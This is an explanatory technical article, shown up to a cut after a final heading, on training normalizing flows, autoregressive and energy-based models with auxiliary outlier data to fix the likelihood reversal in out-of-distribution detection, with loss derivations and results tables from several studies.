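# Training density and energy models with auxiliary outlier data

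## Why would a density model need to be shown outliers?

A density model learns from examples how probability is distributed over all possible inputs. After training on photographs of animals and vehicles, it assigns a number, the likelihood, to any image of the same size. The likelihood should be high for new photographs of that kind and low for most other images, which makes the model a natural tool for detecting inputs that another system, such as a medical classifier, cannot handle reliably. Inputs from the distribution that the model learned to represent are called *in-distribution* data. An *outlier*, or out-of-distribution input, comes from some other distribution.

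Density models seemed attractive for detecting outliers partly because they can be trained without any. The obvious alternative, a classifier that separates normal inputs from abnormal ones, needs examples of both. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) called that requirement a severe flaw where anomalies are rare, as with medical seizures, or where nobody knows them in advance, as with an adversary's inputs. But in the same year, several groups found that density models can rate images plainly unlike their training data as more normal than the training images themselves. One remedy, *outlier exposure*, adds a stand-in set of outliers to training, along with a penalty that grows when the model rates them as too normal.

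### Density, log-likelihood and bits

A density is probability per unit of volume, so its value at a single point is not a probability and can exceed 1. Adding up the density over a region gives the probability of that region, and the total over the whole space must equal 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so it is one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

Density models are usually trained by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average *log-likelihood*, log p(x), over the training images. Here p(x) is the density or probability that the model gives to image x. The negative log-likelihood is the usual outlier score.

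Log-likelihoods of whole images run into the thousands, so papers divide them by the size of the image. *Bits per dimension* is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of colour values. *Bits per pixel* divides by the number of pixels instead, which makes it three times as large for a colour image. Lower means more likely on both scales. A small difference on either scale can mean a very large difference in likelihood. For an image with 3,072 dimensions, a gap of one bit per dimension is a factor of 2³⁰⁷² in likelihood.

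### Three families of model

An *autoregressive model* treats the image as a sequence and multiplies the conditional probabilities of successive values. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The network reads the pixels in a fixed order and, at each step, outputs a distribution for the next one. PixelCNN++ is a widely used image model of this type, and GPT-style language models do the same with tokens of text. Although generating an image is slow because the pixels come one after another, scoring an existing image takes a single pass through the network. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) therefore describes these models as promising for outlier detection.

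A *normalizing flow* is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a vector z of the same size, where z has a simple known density p_Z, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image exactly:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log-density of the Gaussian at z, the point f maps the image to. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. In one dimension, if f(x) = 2x, f doubles the length of every interval, so the density at x is twice the Gaussian density at 2x. With 3,072 dimensions, the determinant would be slow to compute for an arbitrary network. Two widely used flows, RealNVP and Glow, avoid this problem with *coupling layers*. Each layer leaves one part of its input unchanged, and shifts and scales the rest by amounts that a neural network computes from the unchanged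 part. The layer's log-determinant is just the sum of the logarithms of those scales.

An *energy-based model* drops the requirement that the density come out exactly. Its network returns one number for each input, the energy E(x), which is low for inputs the model treats as normal. The density follows from

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

Z is the normalizing constant that makes the total probability equal 1. It is an integral over every possible image, which is impractical to compute exactly for a deep network. Ranking inputs under one trained model doesn't require Z, since it is the same for all of them and lower energy always means higher density. Z matters in training because any change to the energies changes it. It also matters when comparing two models. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) note in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that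 different models' scores differ in scale and offset.

### From a likelihood to a detector

The detection rule flags an input if its log-likelihood falls below a threshold. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe choosing the threshold on held-out in-distribution data to meet a tolerable rate of false alarms. If 5% of held-out images score below the threshold, the rule will flag about 5% of ordinary inputs and, ideally, nearly all outliers.

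There are decent reasons to hope that a density model could detect outliers without being shown any. Because the density must total 1, raising it on the training images means lowering it somewhere else. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) also show, in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that likelihood is the optimal outlier detector if outliers are uniformly distributed. The best test between a known data distribution p and a known outlier distribution q ranks inputs by the ratio p(x)/q(x), which is the same as ranking by p(x) when q is constant. But real outliers, such as photographs of house numbers, are nothing like uniform noise, and a trained model only approximates the true p.

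Two metrics summarize how well a score separates outliers from in-distribution inputs. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random in-distribution input. Random guessing gives 50%. For example, if five in-distribution inputs have outlier scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and four outliers have scores of 4, 6, 7 and 9, the outlier scores higher in 16 of the 20 possible pairs, so AUROC is 80%.

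*FPR95* is the false positive rate at the threshold that detects 95% of the positive class. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class. With only four outliers, the threshold has to catch all of them, so every input scoring 4 or more is flagged. That includes two of the five in-distribution inputs (those scoring 5 and 8), so FPR95 is 40%. Other papers treat in-distribution data as the positive class. The threshold must then accept all five in-distribution inputs, which means accepting every score up to 8. Three of the four outliers are accepted too, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 75%. AUROC does not depend on which class is treated as positive.

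### The reversal on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

In practice the ranking can be reversed. The most familiar case involves two standard collections of small colour images. CIFAR-10 holds photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, horses and trucks, while SVHN holds house numbers cropped from Google Street View, so a person can easily tell them apart.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a Glow flow on CIFAR-10 and measured its likelihood on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets. CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN images 2.389, where lower values mean higher likelihood. The model therefore favoured SVHN, a dataset it had not been trained on, by about 3,300 bits per image. In histograms, the entire SVHN distribution was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few unusual images could not explain the gap. The same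 thing happened with a PixelCNN, with a variational autoencoder (a model that only approximates its likelihood), and with a flow trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because the likelihood curves for the two datasets never crossed during training. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood of all.

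Nalisnick and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to report this for a variety of deep generative models. Choi and colleagues independently found the CIFAR-10 and SVHN case in Glow at the same time. Hendrycks and colleagues came across it in PixelCNN++ while testing outlier exposure, which they proposed for anomaly detectors in general, including classifiers.

The reversal occurs in only one direction. A flow trained on SVHN assigns low likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs and detects them almost perfectly. Kirichenko and colleagues measured both directions for RealNVP and Glow. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) did the same for ResFlow, a flow that does not use coupling layers. All the models in the table are density models trained without outliers.

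| Model | Trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN as outliers (AUROC) | Trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 as outliers (AUROC) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP | 6.0% | 98.4% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Glow | 5.5% | 99.1% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| ResFlow | 2.6% | 99.7% | Kim and Yoon |
| PixelCNN++ | 15.8% | not reported | Hendrycks and colleagues |

An AUROC of 5.5% is far worse than guessing. When a house number is paired with a CIFAR-10 photograph, the house number gets the higher likelihood more than nine times out of ten. Hendrycks and colleagues also report an FPR95 of 98.8% for PixelCNN++, with outliers as the positive class. A threshold that catches 95% of the house numbers would therefore also wrongly flag nearly every CIFAR-10 photograph.

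Flagging inputs whose likelihood is too high, instead of too low, would work only for some pairs of datasets. It would help a CIFAR-10 model detect SVHN images, but an SVHN model would then fail to detect CIFAR-10 images. It would not help with faces either. Against CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the CIFAR-10 flows of Kirichenko and colleagues score 56.0% (RealNVP) and 52.9% (Glow), which is close to guessing whether high or low likelihoods are flagged.

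The effect also occurs in simple statistical models and in newer deep networks. Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of 2% on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair from a plain multivariate Gaussian. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found the same reversal in a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator whose likelihood researchers can estimate closely. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, report that autoregressive, flow and diffusion models all give smooth, uncluttered photographs higher density than busy ones, even within the CIFAR-10 test set. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) describes a similar effect in recordings of brain activity, where segments with completely flat channels receive high likelihoods.

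The problem has exceptions. ResFlow reaches 88% on clothing against handwritten digits in Kim and Yoon's tests, while Kirichenko and colleagues measured 10.8% for RealNVP on the same pair. Wang and colleagues note that certain energy-based models correctly give the usual image outliers lower likelihood, although their experiment suggests that such a model's density estimates away from the training data can still be inaccurate. Density models also do better on features than on pixels. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on the internal features of an ImageNet classifier, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 6.0% to 73.3%. However, this approach relies on a second network already trained on a much broader set of labelled images.

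There are three competing explanations for why density models can assign high density to outliers. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that low-level features dominate the likelihood because flows learn that neighbouring pixels tend to match, which is true of images of house numbers as well as horses. The typicality argument is that the point of highest density can lie far from where nearly all samples fall. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a 784-dimensional Gaussian, where nearly all samples fall in a shell of radius 28 around the peak. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the problem to estimation error, which can be tiny overall and still give a small region of outliers higher density than the training data.

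### Putting outliers into the loss

Whichever explanation is right, one can see from the training objective that nothing in it forbids the reversal. Kim and Yoon start from an identity that they credit to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2022). Write P for the in-distribution data, Q for the outliers and p_θ for the trained model. The average log-likelihood of the in-distribution data minus that of the outliers equals

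KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − KL(P ‖ p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

Here H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model matches the distribution and grows as they differ more. Detection needs the total to be positive. Maximum likelihood directly reduces only KL(P ‖ p_θ). The two entropies depend only on the data, and if house numbers vary less than photographs, H(Q) − H(P) is negative. The total can then be positive only if KL(Q ‖ p_θ), the mismatch between model and outliers, is large enough, and ordinary training has no outlier data to increase it.

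Kirichenko and colleagues give a short proof that, for any bounded density and any finite set of outliers, one can construct a second density that agrees with the first on every training image and is as high as one likes on the outliers. Both densities get the same training score, so the choice between them depends on *inductive bias*, the preference of an architecture and training method for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. This bias is the obstacle here, since Kirichenko and colleagues also found that RealNVP can separate two image collections when trained with a loss that explicitly rewards doing so.

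Outlier exposure supplies the missing data. Hendrycks and colleagues state it as a general objective, to minimize over the model's parameters:

E[ L(x) ] + λ · E[ L_OE(x′, x) ]

L is the model's ordinary loss on an in-distribution input x, which for a density model is the negative log-likelihood. L_OE is the extra loss on an *auxiliary outlier* x′ from the stand-in set. It may also depend on x, so that it can compare the model's scores for x and x′. The weight λ controls how much L_OE counts. At zero the model trains as usual, while a large value favors separation from the auxiliary outliers but may worsen the fit to the in-distribution data. In their experiments with classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, having picked λ on validation outliers so that accuracy barely changed. L_OE can be designed in different ways. A classifier can learn to spread its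 predictions evenly over the classes for an auxiliary outlier, but a density model needs a loss that acts on likelihoods.

The auxiliary outliers must not overlap with the test outliers. Otherwise the method would be the two-class detector that density models were supposed to make unnecessary, trained on the same outliers it is tested on. The method is therefore useful only if cues learned from one set of outliers also help detect *unseen outliers*, kinds that the auxiliary set does not represent. Zhang and colleagues proved that for any detection score, even one built from perfect knowledge of the in-distribution data, there are outlier distributions on which it does no better than chance. The cues can therefore transfer only to some range of outliers, which depends partly on the choice of auxiliary set.

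## How is the penalty added to autoregressive models and flows?

An autoregressive model or a flow gives every input an exact log-likelihood, so an extra training loss can use it directly. Working versions of this penalty limit how much the model can gain by lowering an outlier's likelihood. Without a limit, an objective such as the average log-likelihood of the in-distribution data minus that of the auxiliary outliers has no maximum. The logarithm of a probability falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, so the model can always raise the objective by making an outlier slightly less likely, even one already far below any useful detection threshold.

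### Why plain subtraction fails

A model with a single parameter is enough to show the problem. Suppose the in-distribution data follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and there is one auxiliary outlier at 5. The model is N(0, σ²), so training can change only its width σ. Its log-density at a point x is

log p(x) = −½ log(2πσ²) − x²/(2σ²)

Over the in-distribution data x² averages 1, and at the outlier it is 25. The first term is the same for both and cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

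25/(2σ²) − 1/(2σ²) = 12/σ²

With the correct width, σ = 1, the objective equals 12. It grows without limit as σ shrinks, while the fit to the in-distribution data collapses:

| σ | Average log-likelihood, in-distribution data | Log-likelihood of the outlier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 | −13.4 | 12 |
| 0.5 | −2.2 | −50.2 | 48 |
| 0.1 | −48.6 | −1,248.6 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | −4,996.3 | −124,996.3 | 120,000 |

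At σ = 0.1 the model puts nearly all its probability within 0.3 of zero, but about three-quarters of the in-distribution data lie farther out, so it describes the data very poorly. It still ranks the outlier correctly, but only because every Gaussian centred on zero ranks points by their distance from zero. A network with millions of parameters has no such fixed ranking, so once the outlier term dominates the objective, very little constrains the likelihoods it assigns to in-distribution images.

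Giving the outlier a smaller weight helps only if the weight is very small. If λ multiplies the outlier's log-likelihood, the objective still grows without limit whenever λ is 1/25 or more. With λ = 0.02, it has a maximum at σ² ≈ 0.51. The threshold depends on how far away the outlier is. For an outlier at 10 instead of 5, λ must be below 1/100. A large auxiliary set is likely to contain some very distant outliers, so a weight small enough for all of them may be too small to affect the rest.

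A deep network can do better than the Gaussian because it can lower the density around an outlier without narrowing the distribution everywhere else. However, the objective is still unbounded. *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection using Normalizing Flows* (Schmier, Koethe and Straehle, 2022) trains a flow by subtraction but clamps the outliers' log-likelihood from below "to prevent the loss from diverging".

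### The margin loss

Hendrycks and colleagues compare each auxiliary outlier with an in-distribution image and stop penalizing the model once the outlier is worse by a set amount. For an in-distribution image x_in and an auxiliary outlier x_out, their *margin loss* is

max{0, num_pixels + nll(x_in) − nll(x_out)}

Here nll is the negative log-likelihood of the whole image, so a higher value means a less likely image. The margin, num_pixels, is 1,024 for a 32 by 32 image. The penalty is therefore zero once the outlier's negative log-likelihood exceeds the in-distribution image's by 1,024, or one unit per pixel.

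Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph has a negative log-likelihood of 7,400 and an auxiliary outlier has 6,400, so the outlier gets the higher likelihood. The penalty is 1,024 + 7,400 − 6,400 = 2,024. If training raises the outlier's value to 7,900, the order is right but the gap is still smaller than the required 1,024, and the penalty is 524. The penalty reaches zero when the outlier's value is 8,424. If the value rises to 10,000, the expression inside the brackets is −1,576, which the maximum replaces with zero. Raising the value beyond 8,424 therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, and the pair stops contributing to the penalty's gradient.

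The same device prevents the collapse in the Gaussian example. To keep the arithmetic simple, we apply a margin of 20 to the average gap of 12/σ² instead of to each pair. At σ = 1 the gap is only 12, so the penalty pushes σ down. With λ = 1, training settles at σ² = 0.6, where the gap is exactly 20, because a narrower model would fit the data worse without reducing the penalty. The average log-likelihood of the in-distribution data is then −1.50, compared with −1.42 for the correct model, a small drop next to the collapse under subtraction.

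In practice the loss applies to individual pairs, which makes it stricter than this average version. If any outlier can be paired with any in-distribution image, the penalty reaches zero only when the least likely in-distribution image scores above the most likely outlier by the full margin. Real image datasets overlap too much for that, so some pairs will keep producing a gradient throughout training.

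The loss also depends only on the difference between the two values, so it would be zero for a model that made photographs much less likely, provided that it made the outliers even less likely. Outlier exposure keeps the ordinary training loss, which stops the model from doing this.

### A threshold for the outliers

Kirichenko and colleagues keep the subtraction but ignore any outlier whose log-likelihood is already below a fixed threshold c. Their model maximizes

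(1/N) Σ log p(x) − (1/M) Σ log p(x′) · I[log p(x′) > c]

The first sum runs over N in-distribution images x and the second over the outliers x′. The indicator I equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and M is the number of outliers still above c. When an outlier drops below c, it leaves the sum and M shrinks, so each remaining outlier gets more weight. If only one is left, it has as much weight as all of them together had at the start.

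In the Gaussian example with c = −20, the penalty narrows the model until the outlier's log-density falls to −20, at σ² ≈ 0.65. The outlier then drops out of the loss, and the in-distribution term alone widens the model until the outlier's log-density rises above −20 and the penalty applies again. σ² therefore stays near 0.65 instead of shrinking to zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues set c much lower than this, at −100,000 for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA and −30,000 for the smaller greyscale images of clothing and handwritten digits. With natural logarithms, −100,000 corresponds to about 47 bits per dimension for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs score about 3.5 under Glow, and a model that gave all 256 intensity levels equal probability would score 8. The threshold therefore guards against divergence and takes effect only once the separation is very large. The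 margin of Hendrycks and colleagues is only about half a bit per dimension, if it too is in natural logarithms.

Kirichenko and colleagues used this loss only to test whether RealNVP can separate two image collections. They drew the training and test outliers from the same collection, so the experiment does not measure how well the method would detect unseen outliers. They trained RealNVP, with the same settings as their ordinary models, on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and clothing against digits, and ran each pair in both directions. Their histograms show a clear separation every time, but it did not reliably extend to a third collection.

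### A sigmoid loss on two networks

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, compare the outlier's likelihood under the model with its likelihood under a second network. They first train a general network, p_g, on a broad collection of images. They then train the in-distribution network, p_in, on CIFAR-10 or another target collection, and add a penalty for each image x_g from the broad collection:

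−λ · log sigmoid( [log p_g(x_g) − log p_in(x_g)] / T )

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. Here one can read that value as the probability that x_g belongs to the broad collection rather than the target collection. The penalty is then the usual loss of a two-class classifier, except that its prediction is computed from two likelihoods.

The temperature T sets how large a gap in log-likelihood must be before the penalty fades. Whole-image log-likelihoods differ by hundreds or thousands of *nats*, the unit of log-likelihood in natural logarithms. Without a temperature, a gap of 10 nats would bring the sigmoid to 0.99995 and leave almost no gradient, although 10 nats is only about 0.005 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image. Schirrmeister and colleagues use T = 1,000, so the penalty fades over a much wider range. They set the weight λ, which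 the table leaves out, to 6,000.

| log p_g(x_g) − log p_in(x_g) | Sigmoid | Penalty before weighting | Push on p_in, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 nats | 0.27 | 1.31 | 73% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1,000 nats | 0.73 | 0.31 | 27% |
| 5,000 nats | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.7% |

The penalty can approach zero but never go below it, so reducing it can lower the loss by only a limited amount. Its gradient also shrinks gradually, whereas under the margin loss a pair contributes at full strength until it satisfies the margin and then stops contributing.

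The second network also changes which outliers are penalized most. Image models tend to give smooth pictures a high likelihood whatever they were trained on. Under the margin loss, the likelihood of a smooth auxiliary image must therefore fall a long way before its penalty disappears, while a cluttered image may satisfy the margin from the start. Schirrmeister and colleagues initialize p_in as a copy of the general network, p_g, so the log-ratio starts at zero for every image. The penalty on an image then depends on how far p_in has moved away from p_g on that image.

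This method requires training the general network first, but that network can be reused for any target collection within the same broad domain. p_in can also serve as a detector by itself afterwards.

### PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues ran the original test of the margin loss on a density model. They trained PixelCNN++ normally on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it with outlier exposure for two epochs, or passes through the data, by which time the loss had converged. They took the auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small images from the web, and removed any that also appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They tested the model on eight other sets of images. In the table, outliers are the positive class for FPR95.

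| Test outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Two-valued random noise | 44.2% | 56.5% | 61.4% | 50.3% |
| Computer-generated blobs | 93.2% | 99.5% | 17.2% | 1.3% |
| Textures | 69.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% | 48.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 15.8% | 75.8% | 98.8% | 86.9% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 74.8% | 89.3% | 86.1% | 50.3% |
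| LSUN (scenes) | 76.4% | 90.9% | 76.9% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (other object classes) | 52.4% | 68.5% | 96.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 65.8% | 83.7% | 66.6% | 46.4% |

The penalty has the largest effect on SVHN, where it removes the reversal. This is encouraging because the auxiliary outliers were natural images from the web, with no special focus on house numbers.

The model is still a poor detector of house numbers at a strict threshold. To catch 95% of them, it would also have to flag 86.9% of ordinary photographs. It is almost unusable on CIFAR-100, which contains the same kind of photograph as CIFAR-10 but different classes of object, and where its FPR95 is 89.8%. On two-valued noise, in which every value is randomly −1 or 1, the model remains close to guessing, even though no person would mistake the noise for a photograph.

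In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier with the even-prediction penalty. Its mean AUROC on the same eight test sets rose from 89.3% to 97.8%, with 98.4% on SVHN and 99.8% on the two-valued noise. The classifier had the advantage of class labels, but its result shows that a network trained with these auxiliary outliers can score above 83.7%.

### Language models on the Penn Treebank

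For text, Hendrycks and colleagues used a penalty that acts on the model's predictions instead of the likelihood of a whole sequence. When the text is an auxiliary outlier, the extra loss at each position is

−(1/V) Σ log p(v | preceding tokens)

where the sum runs over all V tokens v in the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when every token has the same probability, 1/V. With a vocabulary of just two words, predictions of 90% and 10% give a loss of 1.20, while 50% and 50% give 0.69, the minimum.

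This loss needs no margin because it has a built-in target, which is for the model to do no better than random guessing on outlier text. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that target is 13.3 bits per word. Going above it would increase the penalty again, because the predictions would no longer be uniform. To meet the target, the model has to recognize an outlier from the text before each word. The first word has no text before it, so the model must make the same prediction there whether an ordinary sentence or an outlier follows.

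Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned two recurrent language models for five epochs, one that predicts words and one that predicts characters. The in-distribution data were the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English news text, and the auxiliary outliers were Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2. The test outliers came from the English Web Treebank, which contains online answers, emails, newsgroup posts, product reviews and blogs. Each detection decision used a sequence of 70 words or 150 characters, and the models kept no memory from one sequence to the next. Carrying memory over would have made detection much easier, because a long stretch of outlier text is easier to recognize than a short one.

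| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR90 before | FPR90 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 81.2% | 99.2% | 48.5% | 0.98% |
| Characters | 77.5% | 86.3% | 99.0% | 89.4% |

The word model became an almost perfect detector, with an AUROC of at least 98.0% on all five kinds of web text. The character model's AUROC also improved, but at the threshold that detects 90% of outliers, it would still flag most ordinary text. Its false positive rate at that threshold (FPR90) varied widely by source, falling from 96.9% to 49.9% on online answers but staying at 100% on weblogs.

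Sample length may explain part of the gap, since 150 characters of English is only about 25 to 30 words, which gives the character model much less text to score. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty can work on text, but both models are small by current standards, so the results are little evidence of how it would affect a modern large language model.

### Glow with margin and sigmoid losses

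Schirrmeister and colleagues made the most direct comparison of two penalties on a density model by testing the margin loss against their own sigmoid loss on the same flow. They trained Glow on a random million of the Tiny Images and then on CIFAR-10 for 250 epochs, with the Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers. The table gives AUROC for the raw log-likelihood of the CIFAR-10 network, without using the general network, averaged over three training runs.

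| Test outliers | No penalty | Margin loss | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.8% | 84.2% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 72.3% | 84.9% |
| LSUN | 69.3% | 82.0% | 94.9% |

Both penalties correct the SVHN reversal and detect SVHN fairly well, but the sigmoid loss scores 11 to 13 percentage points higher than the margin loss on all three test sets. Its advantage on CIFAR-100 matters most, because low-level features such as smoothness help least there. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, since Schirrmeister and colleagues chose T and λ in a brief manual search on CIFAR-10 and do not describe a similar search for the margin loss.

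The margin loss was also less stable than the sigmoid loss in long training runs, where its detection performance improved at first and then dropped substantially. Schirrmeister and colleagues measured this with the log-ratio of the two networks, not the raw likelihood in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned PixelCNN++ for only two epochs, so they would not have seen a late decline. Their PixelCNN++ scores lower than the margin-trained Glow on SVHN (75.8% against 84.2%) and CIFAR-100 (68.5% against 72.3%) but higher on LSUN (90.9% against 82.0%), so the longer training did not help on every dataset.

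It is therefore unclear how long a density model should train with the penalty. For classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues found that including outliers from the start usually works better than adding them at the end. A CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean FPR95 of 6.15% when trained with outliers throughout and 9.50% when trained with them only during fine-tuning, again with outliers as the positive class. Given the decline in Glow, the same may not hold for a flow with a margin loss.

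Log-likelihoods can still reach minus infinity when the penalty is bounded, so anyone who implements such a loss needs a rule for handling them. Schirrmeister and colleagues report that this happened for some images with their sigmoid loss, for numerical reasons. During training, they removed those images from the batch, and skipped the batch if this would have removed more than 75% of it. At test time, they replaced infinite values with −3,000,000. They regard the infinities as expected, because a true outlier should ideally have a likelihood of zero.

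### A flow on a patrolling robot

The experiments with CIFAR-10 use large auxiliary sets that have little to do with the test outliers. A robot operator is more likely to have a few real examples of things going wrong. *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues, 2022) studies this situation with a wheeled robot that patrols the corridors of office and university buildings.

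They collected 132,838 camera frames, of which 105,122 show normal corridors and 27,716 show one of 16 types of anomaly. Some anomalies affect the whole picture, such as a misaligned or defocused camera. Others appear in the scene, such as water on the floor, a person walking past, an open door that should be closed or a few small screws. The training set had 56,066 normal and 18,201 anomalous frames, and the test set came from separate recordings.

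Mantegazza and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, on normal frames only. It turns each frame into 128 numbers. A RealNVP flow with four coupling layers then models the density of those numbers instead of the pixels. They trained the flow with the margin loss added to its ordinary loss, using a weight λ of 1 and a margin of 100, or about 0.8 nats per dimension.

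For comparison, the researchers used the same 128 numbers to train a *binary discriminator*, a classifier that separates in-distribution data from auxiliary outliers. They also used outlier exposure to train a classifier that identifies which of three environments a frame came from, and took its uncertainty as the outlier score.

| Detector | Kind of model | Anomalous frames in training | AUROC |
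|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, squared reconstruction error | Neither density model nor classifier | No | 67% |
| RealNVP | Density model | No | 73% |
| RealNVP with margin loss | Density model | Yes | 80% |
| Binary discriminator | Classifier | Yes | 73% |
| Environment classifier with outlier exposure | Classifier | Yes | 55% |

The margin loss raised the flow from 73% to 80%, averaged over ten runs. The discriminator did no better than the plain flow, although it had the same anomalous frames. The environment classifier did worst. Mantegazza and colleagues suggest that most of the anomalies do not make a corridor harder to recognize, and so do not affect the classifier's uncertainty. The validation set contained no anomalous frames, and the researchers do not state which anomalies they used to choose the margin and weight. If they used the test set, the seven-point gain is somewhat overstated.

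A few anomalous training frames were enough to help. The team varied the number from 2 to 16,384 and repeated each experiment ten times. The flow reached 75% with 64 frames, and the gains levelled off after 1,024. The discriminator did worse than the flow at every size, and with fewer than 64 frames it did significantly worse than a flow trained without anomalies. Combining the two losses is most useful when anomalies are this scarce, because the likelihood term still models normal corridors when there are too few anomalies to learn a boundary.

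Most of the improvement was on types of anomaly that the flow had already seen. In another experiment, Mantegazza and colleagues exposed the flow to between 1 and 12 randomly chosen types, 30 times for each number, and tested the exposed and unexposed types separately. Exposure did not harm detection of the unexposed types, but it helped only slightly, and only when the flow had seen more than six types. The 80% figure comes from a flow trained on all the anomalous frames, so it mostly reflects how well the flow detects familiar problems in new recordings and is weaker evidence about unseen outliers.

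A flow can lower an outlier's likelihood in two ways under the change-of-variables formula. It can map the outlier farther from the centre of the Gaussian, where the density is low, or it can reduce the volume term. Mantegazza and colleagues also found that anomalous test frames landed farther from the centre after exposure than before, so the flow made at least some use of the first method.

Auxiliary outliers do not improve detection in every flow that works on features. Schmier and colleagues added the margin loss to a RealNVP flow on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, with ImageNet photographs as the outliers. The AUROC fell from 65.4% to 65.0% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 82.9% to 81.3% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The robot team's outliers closely matched the anomalies in the test set, whereas these were general photographs, which perhaps gave the flow little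 information about house numbers that the features did not already contain.

### Where the removed probability goes

A density must total 1, so any probability that the penalty removes from outliers must go elsewhere. Recent research on language models suggests that it often does not go to the intended data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses, using a sigmoid loss that widens the gap in log-likelihood between the preferred response and the rejected one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-likelihood of both responses fell on test data, which is called likelihood displacement. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" in the softmax, the function that converts a network's outputs into probabilities. Suppose that four possible outputs have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a gradient step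 of size 1 on the softmax inputs pushes down the last one. The new probabilities are 80.3%, 13.9%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The penalized output loses less than one percentage point, but the most likely output gains more than ten, mainly from the two middle outputs, which were not penalized. The effect is stronger when the penalized output is already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in multiclass logistic regression, so it is not limited to language models. The paper proposes weakening the gradient once a rejected response becomes very improbable, which is similar to using the threshold c. Squeezing may not fully explain displacement, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also lists similarity between the two responses and limited model capacity among the proposed causes.

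These findings come from preference training, not outlier detection, and they do not carry over directly to flows, which have no softmax over possible images. But the margin loss, like DPO's loss, can fall while both likelihoods fall, and only the ordinary training loss works against this. Bits per dimension on held-out in-distribution images would show whether that is enough, but neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Schirrmeister and colleagues tabulate them for their penalized models. The Penn Treebank penalty is less prone to squeezing because it specifies that the probability in an outlier text should go equally to every token.

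## How are energy-based models trained against outliers?

Unlike a flow or an autoregressive model, an energy-based model trains against *negatives* even without outlier exposure. These are inputs whose energy is raised during training, and they are normally samples from the model itself. Outlier exposure replaces or supplements them with images from an auxiliary dataset, which greatly reduces the computation needed for training but changes what the energy represents.

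### The contrastive gradient

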